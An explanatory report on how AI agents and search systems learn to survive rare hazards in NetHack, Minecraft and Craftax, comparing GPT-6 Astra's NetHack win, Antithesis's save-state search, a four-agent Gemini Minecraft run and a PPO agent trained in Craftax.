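When a model's starting score is high, a small gain may reflect either poor learning or little room to improve. A model that achieves 20 of 21 objectives on its first attempt can gain only one more, however well it learns. A benchmark therefore has to be hard enough that even the strongest models start well below the maximum.

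Agents can also practise repeatedly in worlds that change. Doubao (2026) has announced a set of 134 tasks with eight games and simulators, including NetHack, where each run is different and agents have many episodes in which to improve. Researchers could run these games with and without memory of earlier episodes to see whether lessons about kinds of hazard carry over to new layouts. For rare hazards, they could place the same unusual danger in two successive worlds and compare how often the agent dies in the second with and without its record of the first.

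## Case reports: agents in NetHack, Minecraft and Craftax

An agent that plays a whole game has to explore, remember, plan and avoid danger at the same time, often for days. Most reports of such games cover only one or a few runs.

### NetHack before 2026

The first programs to win NetHack were hand-written. Ryan and colleagues count two such wins by 2020, both in an earlier version of the game. One of the winners, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 as a tourist, one of the weakest characters. It predicted the game's random numbers and used actions that take no game time to steer them in its favour. Because it could make random events go its way, it hardly needed to learn about rare dangers. A patch soon removed the exploit.

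In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS held a NetHack competition open to both hand-written programs and neural networks. A hand-written program called AutoAscend came first, though no entry beat the game. Neural networks later trained on AutoAscend's recorded games came closer to its performance but didn't match it. Rare hazards probably explain part of the difference, because a programmer who has read about krakens can handle them with one rule.

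Language models performed much worse at first. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* reports early results on a scale from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for a win. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average, 1.57% over five seeds, and GPT-4o averaged 0.37%. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the third level of the dungeon.

### A language model wins

In January 2026, Kenny, who has played NetHack for years without winning, built a harness by hand and watched several models struggle. In September, GPT-6 Astra won in its third game, as a dwarven valkyrie, after 37,140 turns. The model had built the harness itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness kept the agent's memory in files instead of one long conversation, and helper programs handled the tedious parts of play. The agent could also consult the game's source code.

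Astra therefore had three sources of knowledge in its third game: what it had read about NetHack in training, what it could look up in the source code, and its notes from the first two games. Three games are too few to separate their effects. But according to Kenny, Astra came close to winning the first game, when it had no earlier notes, so most of its skill must have come from training, the source code and whatever it worked out during that game.

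Source code is especially useful against hazards that kill on first contact. An agent that meets an unfamiliar monster can look up what happens if it touches the monster, and so learn the rule without dying. The code does not contain the layout of the current dungeon, however, and the agent has to think to consult the code and then act on what it finds. Kenny notes that a model can explain a particular monster well and then fail to apply that knowledge in play.

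Because Astra looked things up, its win is poor evidence that it could handle a rule nobody had written down. The win is still real; Ryan and colleagues call reading the source code practically a rite of passage for keen human players.

It is also unclear how much Astra improved between games. If it had a one-in-three chance of winning each game and learned nothing in between, it would still win at least one of three about 70% of the time. Ryan and colleagues describe the earlier wins by programs and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow, with lucky seeds and characters suited to beginners. Küttler and colleagues set a far stricter standard of ten wins in a row with random characters. An agent would need to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance of meeting it.

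### Searching with saved states

Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, which makes software for finding bugs in other software. Their system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, and the median time on those seeds is under two minutes. It does this by going back to earlier points in the game. Players cannot do this, which is what makes NetHack so hard.

The system runs the game inside a deterministic hypervisor, a program that simulates a whole computer and always reaches the same state from the same inputs. *What is Antithesis?* explains that the system can therefore return to any state in a run and continue with different inputs. According to documentation from Antithesis, the system feeds the game random inputs, and a guidance component uses reinforcement learning to steer the search towards new and interesting states. The search produces a tree of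 possible histories. For NetHack, a person or an AI agent also describes part of the task, and the search fills in the rest.

Suppose a hero has to survive ten dangers in a row, each with a 50% chance of death. A player who starts a new game after every death survives all ten in one game in 1,024, and faces 2,046 dangers on average before succeeding. Each new game also has a different dungeon. A search that saves the state before each danger and reloads it after a death needs two tries per danger on average, or 20 in total. The search can repeat a situation until it finds a way to survive, whereas a hero in ordinary play would meet that situation only once.

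Something has to change between tries for the outcome to differ, but a small change may be enough. NetHack draws its random numbers in sequence, so an extra step before a fight can change which number determines the result of the first blow. SWAGGINZZZ calculated such changes in advance, but a search can find them by trial and error.

Saved states also make it easier to work out what caused a death. In its account of debugging, Antithesis describes rewinding a program by one second, running a thousand slight variations and counting how many still produce the bug, then doing the same from two seconds back. The same method could help with the hero who ate a strange corpse, drank from a fountain and died. A player with only one life couldn't tell from that death whether the corpse or the fountain was to blame. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 variations starting after the meal end in death, even though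 many of them avoid the fountain, but only 20 of 1,000 do when the hero skips the corpse. The corpse is then almost certainly to blame.

Like Go-Explore's routes, each path that the search finds works in only one dungeon. The 80% is not comparable with Astra's one win in three games, because Astra had to act without information about what came next, while the search could discard every history in which the hero died. A designer could use winning paths from thousands of seeds as demonstrations to train an agent that has to play without saves. Such an agent probably would not learn caution, because the paths include gambles that the search had already tested and found to succeed.

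### Four agents and 605 deaths in Minecraft

Minecraft is a game of mining and building in a randomly generated world of blocks, and its main story ends with a fight against the Ender Dragon. A player who dies normally comes back to life in the same world, at its bed if it has one. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report a run in which four agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Each agent controlled its character by writing short programs, then read the text they returned. The four shared a chat and a set of notes. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, including 69 times to the dragon.

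That is a death every 2.7 minutes for the team, or about every 11 minutes for each agent. If death had been permanent, as in NetHack, the team would have had four lives. The agents might have played more carefully, but at this rate they would probably have lost all four within the first hour, before building the portal to the Nether, the dangerous second dimension where they had to collect materials.

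The team could recover from the deaths because the agents kept what they had learned and most of what they had built, including the portals, the chests and the bridge over the lava. One agent drowned eight metres from a teammate while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, the items that open the way to the dragon. The others sent the teammate the exact spot and the time when the eyes would vanish, and it picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare.

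The agents had general instructions to record what they learned in memory, so that they would not meet the same obstacle twice. When a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items, one agent posted a rule for the team. Two minutes later another posted the underlying cause and a fix. Between attempts at the dragon, the agents read its internal state from the game and wrote down rules: never wait on the arrival platform, approach only while the dragon is perched, and when the dragon gets stuck, reset it by leaving its dimension, the End.

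Seventeen and a half hours into the Minecraft run, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other, because dying was the quickest way to leave the End. They did this so that the game would unload the empty dimension and reset the dragon. Human players use the same shortcut. It works only because players respawn, so an agent that used it in a game with permanent death would lose immediately.

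The dragon still kept recovering its health, because ten crystals on top of tall pillars healed it. An agent pointed this out about 21 hours in and worked out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten in under five hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. Guides to Minecraft have explained the crystals for years, and Faldor and colleagues note that the model had learned a great deal about the game in training. Yet after opening the portal to the End, the team took nearly eight hours to act on what the crystals did. Like Kenny's models in NetHack, the agents seem to have been slow to use information that was probably in their training data.

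The logs show that lessons did spread. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting function, and all four wrote programs containing a helper function with the fix, 655 programs in total. Errors could spread the same way. One agent burned to death and, one second later, reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder, an ingredient of the Eyes of Ender. A teammate took almost three minutes to flag the contradiction.

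It is harder to tell how many deaths the shared rules prevented, because Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, with no second team that played without shared notes. Their agents also had advantages that people lack, such as exact information about blocks behind solid rock, and played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage. These conditions may not be necessary for killing the dragon. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent, with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, did so on Normal difficulty a few weeks earlier.

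### Potatoes after an explosion

The evaluation company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours, and the agent got further than any earlier system in the same test, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Astra had collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls, both needed to reach the dragon, and kept its rare items in a wooden chest next to its bed at camp. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest and the bed.

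After discovering the loss, Astra stopped exploring and fighting, and farmed potatoes for several hours, although viewers of the live stream urged it to move on. It repeatedly reminded itself to carry important items and never to leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for a creeper and reminded itself that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane.

Tom's Hardware describes the agent as "apparently sad and defeated", and IT之家 writes of post-traumatic paranoia, but the agent's behaviour does not establish either. An agent that keeps reading notes about the danger of losing things may choose safe work such as farming each time, whether or not it feels anything. It may also have lost track of its larger plan. IT之家 says researchers have not settled whether the model was simulating emotion or performing worse after a setback.

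Vals AI could test the effect of the notes by saving the game just after the explosion and starting twenty copies, ten of them with the notes about the explosion deleted. If only the copies without the notes went back to exploring, the notes would be the likely reason the others did not. This result would not show whether the model feels anything, but a designer would know what to change.

Astra's new rule was also only partly right. An unprotected chest is a bad place to keep everything, but a player who dies drops what it carries. The Gemini team lost all twelve pieces of its blaze powder when the agent carrying them burned to death. Splitting the items between two distant chests would have been safer. If each chest has a 10% chance of being destroyed and they are far enough apart for the risks to be independent, the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1%.

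Confusing sugar cane with a creeper resembles learning to avoid everything yellow instead of only yellow monsters, and Astra's reminder corrected the mistake. Giving up exploration is harder to correct because, as in the hot-stove effect, an agent that stays on its farm gets no evidence that exploring is still worthwhile.

### Craftax and learning by volume

*Craftax* is a research game modelled partly on NetHack. It generates a new world for every episode and gives a reward the first time the agent unlocks each of 67 achievements, such as making armour or casting a spell. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) used PPO to train a reinforcement learning agent from scratch, using a network with 14 million weights and a recurrent memory. After 20 billion steps, the agent earned a return of 162 (71% of the maximum) and reached the sixth level of the dungeon, two levels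 before the final boss.

At one step per second, 20 billion steps would take about 634 years. Episodes last at most 100,000 steps, so the agent played at least 200,000 of them, and almost certainly many more. An event that occurs once in a million steps would come up about 20,000 times during this training, but would have about a 4% chance of coming up in a game as long as Astra's winning run.

More episodes help only with situations the agent can reach. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps and found that random play could not reach 53 of the 67 achievements. The network entered the dungeon in about four of those episodes. Each skill the agent learns brings the next one within reach. Suppose an agent that enters the dungeon has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a certain item there. The untrained network would find it in about four episodes in a million.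 An agent trained to enter the dungeon every time would find it in one episode in 1,000, or 250 times as often.

The same dependence can keep hazards on the deepest levels rare even after billions of steps. The agent's deaths did no lasting harm, because a new episode followed each one. Cornelisse's result is therefore good evidence that an agent without any prior knowledge can go far in worlds that never repeat, but its training involved so many deaths that it would not be feasible outside a simulator.

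### Knowledge, retries and experience

| Run | Knowledge before play | What follows a death | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, NetHack | Text read in training, source code | A new game in a new dungeon | Three games, the last of 37,140 turns | One win |
| Antithesis, NetHack | A partial description of the task | Return to an earlier state | Up to five minutes of search per seed | Winning path on nearly 80% of seeds |
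| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents, Minecraft | Text read in training | Return to life in the same world | 27 hours, 605 deaths | Dragon killed |
| GPT-6 Astra, Minecraft | Text read in training | Return to life in the same world | 141 hours | Stores lost before the dragon fight |
| Cornelisse's agent, Craftax | None | A new episode in a new world | 20 billion steps | 71% of maximum return |

The amounts of experience are not directly comparable, because a turn in NetHack, a step in Craftax and an hour in Minecraft are different units. But the gap between Astra's three games of NetHack and the 20 billion steps in Craftax is too large for the difference in units to explain. Much of Astra's experience came second-hand, from a model trained on what thousands of NetHack players had written about why their characters died, rather than from learning hundreds of thousands of times more per turn.

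The runs would therefore differ most when a rule is new to everyone. Suppose a new version of NetHack made one kind of apple deadly. Astra could find the change in the source code if it checked, and the search could go back to the moment before the bite. After a similar change in Minecraft, one of the Gemini agents would die, return and post a warning, while an agent trained like Cornelisse's would need many deaths before it reliably avoided the apples. To avoid dying, a player with one life and no access to the code would have to distrust an apple that had always been safe.
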